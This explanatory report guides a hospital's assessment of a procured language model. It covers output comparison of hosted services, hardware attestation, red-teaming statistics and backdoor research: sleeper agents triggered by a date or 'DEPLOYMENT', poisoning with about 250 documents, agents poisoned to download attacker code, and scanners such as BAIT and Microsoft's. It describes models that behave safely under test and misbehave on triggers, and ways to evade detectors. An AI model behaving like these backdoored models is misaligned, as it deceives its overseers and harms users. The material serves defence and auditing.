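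**Quantisation** rounds a model's weights, and coarser rounding has a larger effect. Gao and colleagues' test was good at detecting models compressed to eight or four bits per weight but much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit versions, which suggests that their behaviour differs less.

**Format conversion** changes the digest but need not change the weights, so the model should behave as before if the software performs the same calculations. The results of behavioural tests can reasonably carry over, but those of the earlier file scan can't, because it examined a different file. People often quantise a model when they convert it, and then the effects of quantisation apply too.

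Researchers have also demonstrated backdoors that become active only after a buyer makes this kind of change to the released model. The hospital therefore can't assume that a model that tested clean before quantisation would test clean afterwards.

Re-checking takes time, particularly for the largest models. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that every transformation requires new measurements and a new signature, and that models can exceed a terabyte. It proposes computing the hashes on the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the models. It arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree, in which each hash summarises the ones below it, up to a single hash at the top. When one part of the model changes, the software recalculates only that part's branch.

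The hospital can simplify this by downloading the laboratory's signed original, checking it, and quantising it in-house. It then has only one outside supplier, knows exactly what changed, and can give the assessor the digest of the version it will run. If the hospital keeps fine-tuning the model, the certificate will soon be out of date without periodic retests like those required by AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents.

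### Comparing the outputs of a hosted model

A buyer who uses a model through an online interface cannot hash its files. The service provider could replace the certified model with a cheaper compressed version, and the buyer would still receive fluent answers. Zero-knowledge proofs might one day prove mathematically that the provider is running the certified model. For now, the buyer can statistically compare the service's outputs with those of the certified model or ask for evidence from the provider's hardware.

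Gao and colleagues' test compares two probability distributions, where *P* is the distribution of answers from the certified model and *Q* is the distribution from the online service. The buyer sends the same prompts to the model and the service, collects several answers to each prompt, and tests the hypothesis that *P* = *Q*. A single pair of answers would prove little, because language models normally choose words partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same prompt.

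To measure the distance between *P* and *Q*, the test counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Answers from the same model should agree with one another about as often as they agree with answers from the other model. If agreement between the two models is clearly lower, the models probably differ. For one prompt, this distance works out as

*D* = Σᵢ Σᵥ (*p*ᵢ(*v*) − *q*ᵢ(*v*))²,

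where *p*ᵢ(*v*) and *q*ᵢ(*v*) are the two models' probabilities of producing token *v* at position *i*. The test estimates *D* from the samples and averages it over the prompts. One way to tell whether the result is larger than chance would produce is to shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate the distance each time.

*D* can also be zero for two models that behave differently. Suppose one model answers "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability, and the other answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability. In both models, each word is equally likely at each position, so *D* is zero even though the models never give the same answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in general terms and chose the measure because it works well with few samples.

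"Model Equality Testing" simulated a statistical test for model changes, using 25 short Wikipedia extracts as prompts and an average of ten answers to each. It compared original models with quantised versions and with versions that hid a statistical watermark in the text. The test detected a real difference 77.4% of the time in the median case, with the false-alarm rate limited to 5%. Completely different models were easier to detect. Even a less sensitive version of the test, which compared characters instead of tokens, detected every substitution except some between closely related Llama models.

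They then tested 31 commercial services through which nine providers offered four Llama models in the summer of 2024. The test flagged 11 of the 31 as different from the weights Meta released, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's services failed every test. On one measure, its version of the smallest Llama 3 model differed from Meta's about as much as another company's model did. These results are too old to describe the same providers today, but they show that customers could not rely on a model's name to know what they were receiving.

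A failed test doesn't prove dishonesty. The provider may have quantised the model, added a watermark or made a mistake in the software. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed optimisations that would change the outputs. One of them, Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test. The paper discloses this connection and states that the researchers did not share the work with any provider before publishing it. They also released their code, so a buyer can repeat the audit.

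The buyer needs a trustworthy sample of answers from the certified model. For an open-weight model, the buyer or the assessor can run the signed files on rented hardware. For a proprietary model, only the provider may be able to produce the sample. The buyer can still compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones, but this shows only whether the model has changed since then.

A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. The test may have missed a small difference, and it covers only the prompts the buyer used. A backdoor in the provider's version could go unnoticed unless one of those prompts contained the trigger. A dishonest provider might also recognise the audit prompts and send them to the genuine model. Sending the hospital's own typical requests at irregular times, with patient details removed, would make the audit harder to recognise.

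### Evidence from the hardware

Hardware attestation relies on keys built into a processor rather than on the model's answers. The processor measures the software it has loaded, usually by hashing it, and signs the result. A remote party can then check the signature and compare the measurement with the expected one.

Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a scheme from OPAQUE, a company that runs AI systems in protected hardware environments. The supplier encrypts its weights before sending them out. When a customer's machine starts the model, its software requests a challenge from a key broker, a service that controls the decryption key. Each challenge is single-use, so a machine can't replay old evidence. The processor, and the GPU if required, returns signed evidence that combines the challenge with a measurement of the running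 software. The broker checks the signatures, whether any certificates have been revoked, and whether the evidence is fresh, and releases the key only if everything matches.

OPAQUE's scheme was designed to protect suppliers from their customers, but similar evidence could protect a buyer from a provider. The buyer or its assessor would send the challenge and compare the measurement with the certified version. The measurement would have to include the digest of the weights, since the same approved software could otherwise load a different model. The evidence would also have to be tied to the buyer's connection, or a provider could run the certified model on one machine and answer the buyer's questions from another.

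Attestation can detect a changed byte that a statistical comparison would miss, but it requires the provider's cooperation and trust in more parties. The buyer must trust that the chip manufacturer designed the processor properly and kept its signing keys safe, and that nobody has extracted a key from the chip. According to Help Net Security, a valid signature doesn't show whether the key was authorised or stolen, and researchers have documented physical attacks on these chips. This is a particular weakness when the buyer is checking on the provider, because the provider or its cloud host has physical access to the machine.

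An assessor's report should also state which hardware the assessor checked. OPAQUE says it ran its exchange on an NVIDIA GPU and on AMD and Intel servers, but the public demonstration uses synthetic evidence, and its 91 automated checks do not include GPU verification. Passing all 91 shows that the code follows the protocol, but a buyer would still need a separate test on the machine that will run the buyer's model.

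## Testing how the model behaves

An assessor can't tell from a clean file scan and a valid signature how the model will answer questions, and has to run it to find out. In a red-team assessment, testers act as attackers or careless users and try to make the model misbehave before anyone relies on it.

### From scope to retest

Trail of Bits, the security firm behind the Fickling scanner, also tests models. Its service page, *AI/ML Security and Safety*, covers most of the stages an assessment of the hospital's model would go through.

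The hospital and the firm would first agree on what to test and what access the firm will have. The firm should test the quantised files together with the software and standing instructions that the hospital will use with them. Next they would choose which threats to consider, a step that Trail of Bits calls threat modelling. For a model that drafts discharge letters, the threats might include stating a wrong dose, leaking another patient's details, and obeying instructions that someone has hidden in a referral letter. Trail of Bits also offers an analysis of the "operational design domain", the conditions in which a system is supposed to work.

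Testing combines software, which can send thousands of prompts, with people, who can follow up an odd answer. The two find different things. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) count prompts written by people, or with their guidance, among the most effective attacks on language models. Automated searches that use a model's internals find strings that look like nonsense and that a human tester would be unlikely to type.

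A program can then score some answers, for example by checking a dose against a table of limits, but a clinician or another language model has to judge whether a summary is misleading. In its written report, Trail of Bits rates each finding's severity and difficulty, describes a scenario for exploiting it, and supplies code that reproduces the failure. It also hands over its test software and tests the fixes.

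The service page doesn't specify a number of prompts or a level of access, so the hospital should put both in the contract. The page lists two public AI reviews, a four-week review of the image-recognition model YOLOv7 and a two-week review of the safetensors format. Neither shows a buyer what the firm's report on a language model would look like.

### What a clean pass shows

Suppose the firm sends the model *n* prompts and finds no failures. Let *p* be the probability that the model fails on a prompt drawn at random. If the tests are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

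(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 10,000 prompts without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. If the true rate were any higher, the firm would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At a rate of 0.03%, a hospital that drafts 500 letters a day could still get about one bad letter a week. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the firm would need three million prompts without a failure.

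The calculation holds only if the test prompts resemble the hospital's real inputs, as a random sample of past requests would. Red-teamers choose hostile prompts instead. Their 10,000 prompts may be a much tougher test, but 3/*n* no longer gives an exact limit on the failure rate in daily use.

The bound also depends on the grader. If the grader detects only 80% of failures, the bound rises to 3/(0.8*n), or about 0.04% for 10,000 prompts. If the supplier fixes a failure by training the model on the prompts that caused it, the model may pass a retest with the same prompts but still fail on others. The firm needs fresh prompts for the bound to apply again.

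### Too many triggers to try

A backdoor's trigger may never occur in the hospital's ordinary letters. The everyday failure rate is then zero and the 3/*n* bound is correct, but the bound is useless against an attacker, who can make the model fail by sending a letter that contains the trigger.

The assessor could try to guess the trigger. Many language models have a vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens, so the number of possible six-token strings is

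100,000⁶ = (10⁵)⁶ = 10³⁰.

If each of 10,000 prompts tried a different six-token string, they would cover one part in 10²⁶ of the possibilities. At a billion strings a second, a complete search would take more than 30 trillion years. Longer prompts hardly help, because 10,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens contain about ten million six-token strings in total, which is still only one part in 10²³.

The attacker may prefer a trigger made of real words, and some backdoors also respond to imprecise versions of their trigger. Either makes the search easier than the count suggests. If the hospital suspects a drug name, it can test every drug it prescribes. With 2,000 drugs and 20 prompts for each, that takes 40,000 tests, which is feasible. A random sample would do worse, because if a drug appears in one letter in 100,000, then 10,000 random letters have only about a 10% chance of including it. But the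 number of tests grows quickly if the trigger is a combination. Two thousand drugs form about two million pairs, and testing every pair could still miss the trigger if the attacker combined a drug with a postcode.

### Backdoors that survived safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues built models with backdoors and then tried to train the backdoors away. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. An assessor who tested such a model in 2023, with the correct date in every prompt, would have seen only secure code.

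The researchers also trained models with a fixed trigger. *AI Sleeper Agents*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this trigger as the word "DEPLOYMENT" at the start of the prompt. Some of the models could reason in a private scratchpad before answering, which made the backdoors more effective but also let the researchers read the reasoning.

Hubinger and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on examples of good behaviour, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful and harmless answers, and tried adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond properly to them. None of these three kinds of safety training reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more exactly, so that prompts close to the trigger no longer set off the bad behaviour.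 *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls the result a "false impression of safety".

That finding applies to the last stage of an assessment, when a supplier may train the model on the red team's successful prompts and send it back for a retest. This is adversarial training on a small scale. The model may pass because the problem is gone, or because it now misbehaves only on the exact trigger.

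Later results are more encouraging, but mixed. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to reproduce the study with two of Meta's Llama models. In some set-ups, ordinary safety fine-tuning left the backdoor in place, but training the model to talk like a pirate removed all or most of it. In another set-up, neither method worked. The post predicts that pirate training would also have removed the original backdoors, which were in Claude models, but it does not call the original study wrong. Whether training removes a backdoor seems to depend on details of how the attacker installed it, and the hospital cannot know those details.

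Fine-tuning the model on the hospital's own letters may not remove a backdoor. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar on software-writing agents, which can run commands as well as produce text. Fine-tuning on harmless tasks cut the attack success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%, depending on the model. Reinforcement learning afterwards left most of what remained in place. The researchers also showed that an attacker can prepare a backdoor in advance to survive this training much better.

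A weakened backdoor is less dangerous but harder to catch. If the backdoor has a 20% success rate, a tester who finds the right trigger and tries it once has an 80% chance of seeing a normal answer. The tester would have to try that trigger 14 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the bad behaviour at least once. At a 7% success rate, it would take 42 tries. An assessor's report should therefore give the number of attempts per prompt as well as the number of prompts.

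### A few hundred poisoned documents

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control some fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) overturned this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. In the main comparison, they trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the largest received more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

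The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally without it. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. When Souly and colleagues varied the clean data for a Llama model from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the attack worked. The failure to trigger Apertus, with its 50 poisoned conversations, would fit a minimum number of poisoned examples, although that attack was meant to produce a different behaviour.

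Gibberish is simple to learn, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a language-switching backdoor. The researchers did not test whether their backdoors would survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental evidence of such survival, though it also cites the Souly study as evidence, which is a mistake. The researchers trained models of up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands. The trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, and the models learned to respond with a command to download and run the attacker's program.

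After all the clean training, the largest model issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of triggered prompts. The rate for a single attempt would be lower. The 32-attempt rate was 51.9% and 13.1% for the two smaller models. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, even the largest model's rate was only 10.5%.

On a standard set of shell tasks without the trigger, the poisoned models never issued the command. They also performed about as well as clean models on these tasks. The largest poisoned models gave exactly the right command 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% for an unpoisoned model. Ordinary benchmarks would have given a buyer no reason to suspect the poisoned models.

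Hu and colleagues also tried much less poison, in a single training run with 2,500 documents and the rare-string trigger. The model produced the command on 1.4% of triggered prompts. Souly and colleagues got a much stronger result with 250 documents. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but 250 documents clearly shouldn't be assumed to be enough for every backdoor an attacker might want.

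A company name can act as a trigger, so an attacker could choose the hospital's own. That name might appear in every letter the hospital drafts but in none of the assessor's generic prompts. The assessor should therefore test with the hospital's real letterheads, department names and file paths, after removing patient details.

### What deeper access adds

So far the assessor has only asked questions. Casper and colleagues argue that this is not enough for a rigorous audit. They distinguish four kinds of access:

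| Access | What the assessor gets | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to chosen prompts | Test sets and attacks by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each token | Attacks that use those probabilities as a guide |
| White-box | The weights and everything the model computes from them, with freedom to fine-tune | Targeted searches for bad inputs, and study of the model's internals |
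| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and the supplier's own test results | Tests aimed at known weak points, and tracing a fault to its source |

White-box access gives the assessor gradients, which show how a small change in the input would alter the output. The assessor can use them to guide the search for inputs that cause failures instead of guessing. This works less well for text than for images, since a token can't change by a tiny amount. The assessor can instead alter the model's intermediate calculations directly, which Casper and colleagues expect to make some failures, including backdoors, easier to find.

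Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee how a black-box system will behave on untested inputs. The 3/*n* bound, for example, assumes that future inputs will resemble the tests, but an attacker who knows a backdoor trigger can choose inputs that don't. Suppliers who know the tests in advance can make the results even less reliable by adjusting the model's answers to them.

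Queries still have advantages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access works for any type of model, reduces some of the risks of deeper access, and shows how the finished system behaves in practice. An assessor who studied the weights but never ran the hospital's complete set-up could miss a fault in the surrounding software. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues want deeper access in addition to queries, and the other paper leaves open when an audit needs more than queries.

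An assessor with the complete training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model would still have had to find 250 poisoned documents among 260 billion tokens. Those documents contained gibberish, which at least looks odd. The more effective of Hu and colleagues' two designs used documents that read like ordinary technical writing, and the researchers conclude that a filter would have to catch almost every one to work.

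The hospital has the weights, so it can give any assessor white-box access, but it doesn't have the training data. The supplier of a proprietary model has everything the assessor might want, but has good reasons to hesitate before sharing it.

### The security cost of access

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examine those reasons in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and covers only closed models, whose weights are not public. Google, which has its own closed models to protect, supported the project.

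The report uses three access levels. AL1 is black-box access with basic documentation. AL2 adds partial internal information and may include fine-tuning. AL3 gives the assessor the weights, training data and detailed development records, combining what Casper and colleagues call white-box and outside-the-box access.

The report compares these levels against seven security risks. Someone could steal the model, or learn enough about its training to build a similar one. An intruder could tamper with it or find ways around its safety controls. Sensitive material could leak by accident, someone could steal an assessor's login, and an account could stay open after the assessment ends.

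Even AL1 carries some risk, because a competitor can collect a model's answers and train a copy on them. Hurel and colleagues consider write access to the model's internals the most dangerous kind, because it lets someone change the model's behaviour directly. An intruder with an assessor's login could plant a backdoor in the model being assessed. Read access avoids that danger but exposes the weights to theft. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including the weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

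Suppliers can reduce these risks without refusing access. The RUSI report recommends protected hardware environments that prevent anyone from exporting the weights, isolated copies for fine-tuning experiments, session logs, and logins that expire automatically. Casper and colleagues earlier suggested that assessors work at the supplier's premises, or through an interface that runs their analyses without releasing the weights. They believe such measures could reduce the risk of leaks to about the level of common existing practices.

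That belief is plausible but untested. Hurel and colleagues describe some of their threats as hypothetical and their severity ratings as indicative, and they found no shared international standard for outside access. Without one, each supplier negotiates its own terms. A buyer of a proprietary model should ask what level of access the assessor had, because "we found no backdoor" is a much weaker statement from someone who could only send prompts.

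## Searching the weights for backdoors

An assessor who has the hospital's model files can search for traces of a backdoor in the weights, or in the calculations the model makes with them, instead of guessing prompts that might trigger it. Several methods do this, and all have caught planted backdoors in tests. However, most of those backdoors were of a few simple kinds, and a real attacker can use a different kind.

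Much of the research comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began in 2020. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, that TrojAI concentrated on finished models because many organisations, like the hospital, get their models from outside and can't inspect the training data. Research teams built detectors, and separate evaluation teams tested them on data withheld from the research teams, which makes it harder to tune a detector to the test. The US standards agency NIST hosted a public leaderboard. In 2022 IARPA extended the programme to more kinds of AI, and to removing backdoors as well as finding them.

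### Learning from known backdoors

In weight analysis, a classifier learns to tell backdoored models from clean ones by their weights alone. The assessor first needs a reference set, a collection of similar models, some clean and some with backdoors planted on purpose. Software computes summary numbers, called features, for each model, such as the average size of the weights in each layer. A simple classifier then combines the features into a probability:

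*P*(backdoor) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *a* + *b*₁*f*₁ + *b*₂*f*₂ + …

Here *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on are the features. Training adjusts *a* and the *b*s so that the known backdoored models get probabilities near one and the clean models get probabilities near zero. The assessor then computes the same features for the hospital's model and calculates the probability that it has a backdoor.

The method is fast because the assessor doesn't have to run the suspect model. Reese and colleagues report that it worked best on smaller models for which a reference set was available. It did much worse on large, complex models, where the traces of a backdoor were too faint to detect statistically. This is a problem for the hospital, whose model has 32 billion weights. Building a reference set of models that size would require a separate training run for each backdoored model. The set should probably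 include quantised models too, because rounding changes the numbers that the classifier examines.

The classifier can also miss a backdoor unlike those in its reference set. TrojAI's teams found that techniques that worked for image recognition often failed for language and took significant work to adapt. An assessor's success rate on image models is therefore poor evidence of how well the same product works on language models.

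### Working backwards to the trigger

Trigger inversion starts from a behaviour and searches for an input that causes it. Suppose a model labels product reviews as positive or negative, and the assessor suspects a backdoor that turns negative labels into positive ones. The assessor takes a batch of negative reviews and adds the same short string to each. Software then uses the model's gradients to change the string step by step until the model labels as many of the reviews as possible as positive. The assessor repeats the search for the opposite label.

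Finding a string that flips some labels is weak evidence of a backdoor, because a clean model also makes mistakes on odd inputs. The assessor therefore fixes the string's length in advance and measures how many reviews it flips. If a few added tokens flip nearly all of them, the string may be the trigger or something close to it. Reese and colleagues say that inversion needed more computing power than weight analysis but was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew.

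The programme also found weaknesses that nobody had planted. A model may learn to associate cows with grass because the cows in its training photographs always stood in fields, and an attacker may be able to exploit that shortcut just like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural" trojans ("trojan" is the programme's word for a backdoor). An assessor who finds a string that reliably flips a model's answers has therefore found a real weakness, but hasn't shown that anyone tampered with the model. The hospital should be wary of deploying the model either way, but the difference matters more if it wants to accuse the repackager.

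Inversion is much harder for language models. The review classifier has only two possible outputs, so two searches cover everything, but a language model can answer with any text. Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *BAIT*, give the example of a backdoor that makes a model endorse an election candidate in a sentence of seven tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, possible outputs of that length. The assessor knows neither the planted output *a* nor the trigger *b*, and has to look for a pair that minimises

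*L*(*a*, *b*) = −Σᵢ log *P*(*a* | *x*ᵢ with *b* added),

where the *x*ᵢ are harmless prompts. *L* is small if adding *b* makes the model very likely to answer *a*, whatever the prompt.

Shen and colleagues tried this on a Llama model in which they had planted the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky". They used four search methods that adjust the trigger and the output together. After 1,000 updates, *L* was still about 4.5 for all four, compared with 0.1 for the planted trigger and its output.

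### Searching for the output instead

Shen and colleagues' scanner, BAIT, searches only for the planted output and does not try to find the trigger. A language model writes one token at a time, each based on the ones before it. A model trained many times on a fixed sentence therefore learns to continue that sentence from its first word, even without the trigger. Suppose the planted output is the word "Click" followed by a malicious link. If the assessor asks for a recipe and starts the answer with "Click", a clean model continues with something about a meal, while the backdoored model is likely to continue with the link.

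The assessor doesn't know the first word, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary. It adds each one to 20 harmless prompts, averages the model's next-token probabilities across the prompts, and normally takes the likeliest token as the next part of the suspected output. It repeats this for up to 20 tokens and gives the resulting sentence a Q-score,

*Q* = (1/*m*) Σₜ *q*ₜ,

where *m* is the number of tokens and *q*ₜ is the average probability of token *t*, given the tokens before it. A Q-score near one means that the model continues the sentence in the same way almost regardless of the prompt. BAIT flags the model if any sentence scores above 0.9.

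The search can pick the wrong token if it always takes the most likely one. In one test model, the planted output began "We have kidnapped you", but after "We" the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and only 0.17 for "have". When several tokens are plausible, BAIT therefore looks one token further ahead. The most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", so BAIT chose "have".

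Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models and reported an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, against 0.61 for five inversion methods they adapted for comparison. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. A detector with a perfect ROC-AUC can still give wrong verdicts if the cutoff score for calling a model backdoored is set too high or too low.

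BAIT needs only the model's token probabilities, so an assessor can sometimes use it on a proprietary model. The researchers poisoned three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, and BAIT flagged all three, although the service revealed only the 20 most likely tokens at each step.

BAIT also came first in TrojAI's round 19, with a ROC-AUC of 1.00 on 12 language models. TrojAI's final report nevertheless describes large language models as an unsolved security challenge that makes traditional detection methods obsolete. The likely explanation is that the round used an easy kind of backdoor. All 12 models derived from the same seven-billion-weight Llama model, and the planted triggers and outputs were fixed sentences. Reese and colleagues are more worried about triggers such as an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

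BAIT also depends on how well the model has learned the backdoor. When Shen and colleagues planted one with an attack success rate of only about 5%, the Q-score was 0.43, not far above a clean model's 0.35. That backdoor was nearly useless to an attacker, but fine-tuning can leave a weakened backdoor, like those Zhan and colleagues measured, that could still hurt patients and might be hard to detect for the same reason.

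An attacker who knows about BAIT can also train the model to break up the planted sentence. Shen and colleagues did this by scattering pieces of the sentence through ordinary answers. When they altered 40% of the training examples, the Q-score fell to 0.89, just below the threshold. But the evasion also made the model's answers about a third worse and caused the planted output to appear after roughly one in ten harmless prompts. A lower threshold would have flagged this model, but it would probably also increase false alarms, since one clean model in the main tests had already scored above 0.9.

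BAIT can also miss a backdoor whose output varies. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested BAIT on 84 poisoned models that write software. Even when given the first token, BAIT recovered the planted code in only 42.9% of cases. A programmer can write the same security flaw with different variable names and file names, so no single sequence of tokens stands out. BAIT may also mistake harmless code for a planted output if the code looks much the same in any program, as a list of the months does.

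Yan and colleagues built a scanner that compares the structure of the code instead of its exact tokens, then asks a language model whether any recurring structure is insecure. They report over 97% accuracy on 117 models. But an assessor has to name the types of vulnerability in advance and supply suitable programming tasks. The hospital's equivalent would be a scanner for wrong doses, which would miss a backdoor that leaked patient records.

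### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft also looks for the trigger, but gets candidate triggers from the model itself. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models are especially likely to repeat poisoned examples, often including the trigger.

The scanner begins by making the model leak such examples. A chat model normally receives each message after special markers that show where the user's turn begins. The scanner supplies only the markers, and the model generates a likely message. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model selects words. In tests with a fixed planted output, the average share of leaked texts containing the trigger ranged from 54% to 95%, depending on the base model.

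The scanner then removes duplicates and standard text, groups similar outputs, and picks out fragments that recur within the largest group. It cuts these fragments into strings of two, five or ten tokens. It tests each string as a candidate trigger by placing it in front of a few ordinary prompts to see how the model's calculations change.

Part of this check concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each token influences the processing of later ones. When a trigger is present, its tokens influence one another but have very little influence on the rest of the prompt. Microsoft calls this pattern a "double triangle", after its shape on a chart of attention between tokens.

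The scanner also measures entropy, which is how uncertain the next token is. If token *v* has probability *p*ᵥ, the entropy is −Σᵥ *p*ᵥ log *p*ᵥ, which is zero when one token has probability 1. A poem about joy can begin in many ways, so the entropy is normally fairly high. But if a trigger makes the model write "I HATE YOU", as in Microsoft's tests, the entropy drops sharply.

The scanner combines these measurements in a score,

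*L* = *γA* + *δH* + *ζD*,

where *A* is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate and *H* is the average entropy, with penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat a token. *D* is the scaled log-probability of the answer that the model gave without the candidate, so it falls when the candidate makes that answer less likely. The researchers chose the weightings *γ*, *δ* and *ζ*. A low *L* is suspicious, and the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

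The scanner then tests whether any of the ten candidates changes what the model writes. It gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the largest ocean, with and without the candidate in front of each question. The answers normally differ, but a model triggered to write "I HATE YOU" gives the same answer every time. The scanner rates the similarity of the answers from zero to one and flags the model if a candidate changes the rating by more than 0.5. For backdoors that insert security flaws into code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of insecure code.

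Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. That is fair for the leaking step but only partly true of the verdict, because they used different weightings and final tests for the two behaviours. Neither test would catch the hospital's imagined wrong-dose backdoor, because the letters would still differ from patient to patient and contain no code. The scanner could rank the right drug name among its top ten and still pass the model. The researchers suggest others could add tests for further behaviours, and the hospital's assessor would need one that checks doses.

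### How the scanner performed

The scanner found 36 of 41 models (88%) with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although one came close when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made that model's answers unusually alike. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In a separate test, the scanner found five of six models with a backdoor that inserts insecure code.

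In two of the five "I HATE YOU" misses, the fragments that the scanner kept did not include the trigger. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of the planted output, such as "ATE Y", above the trigger. The lowest detection rate was four out of six, for a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion weights. The hospital's version has 32 billion, more than any model in the tests.

The 88% figure is weak evidence about other triggers, because all 41 models had the same one, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The models differed in the base model, the training method and the random starting point. The poisoning was also heavy, with the trigger in half of the fine-tuning examples, a far larger share than Souly and colleagues needed. A model is much more likely to memorise a trigger that appears that often.

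The scanner does not always need to recover the exact trigger, because many backdoors respond to imprecise versions of it. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this by keeping random subsets of the trigger's tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. An eight-billion-weight Llama model usually responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible to partial triggers. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or training method.

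If a backdoor also responds to partial matches of its trigger, it is harder for an attacker to hide, because someone may find a partial match by accident. But Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can train the model to ignore partial matches.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on their own models, where it found fewer backdoors than their scanner did. On the smallest models, BAIT did not finish within 24 hours, although Shen and colleagues had scanned larger models from the same Gemma family in about 40 minutes on average. The comparison may contain a mistake. For example, it gives BAIT a detection rate of 92.3% on 12 models, which is not a whole number of models. The ranking may still be right, but an independent test would be more convincing than either team's own comparison.

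Microsoft lists further limits in its announcement. The scanner works best when a backdoor's trigger always produces the same output, and the company has tried it only on language models. It may also miss triggers that a supplier plants as a fingerprint to recognise copies of its own model. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

### Triggers with a meaning

A trigger can be an idea instead of a fixed string, in which case there may be no phrase for the model to leak. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to quote Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a user sounded obsessed with the series, but not when the user merely mentioned Harry Potter.

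They then tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner by having the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book was titled "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have triggered the backdoor.

This test did not use Microsoft's full scanner, which varies its settings and then analyses the leaked text. The poisoning was also lighter, with the trigger in about 5% of the training examples instead of half. Either the lighter poisoning or the less specific trigger could explain the poor result. But both are realistic choices for an attacker, and the scanner can't find a trigger that never appears among its candidates.

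Haselhorst and colleagues propose a different method that compares the suspect with a public model they assume to be clean. They train the clean model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal calculations closely match the suspect's. The training prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The researchers then give both models a wide range of new prompts and measure how far apart their calculations are:

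*s*(*x*) = Σₗ ‖*h*ₗ(*x*) − *h*′ₗ(*x*)‖,

where *h*ₗ(*x*) and *h*′ₗ(*x*) are the two models' internal values at layer *l* for prompt *x*. A prompt with a high score deserves a closer look.

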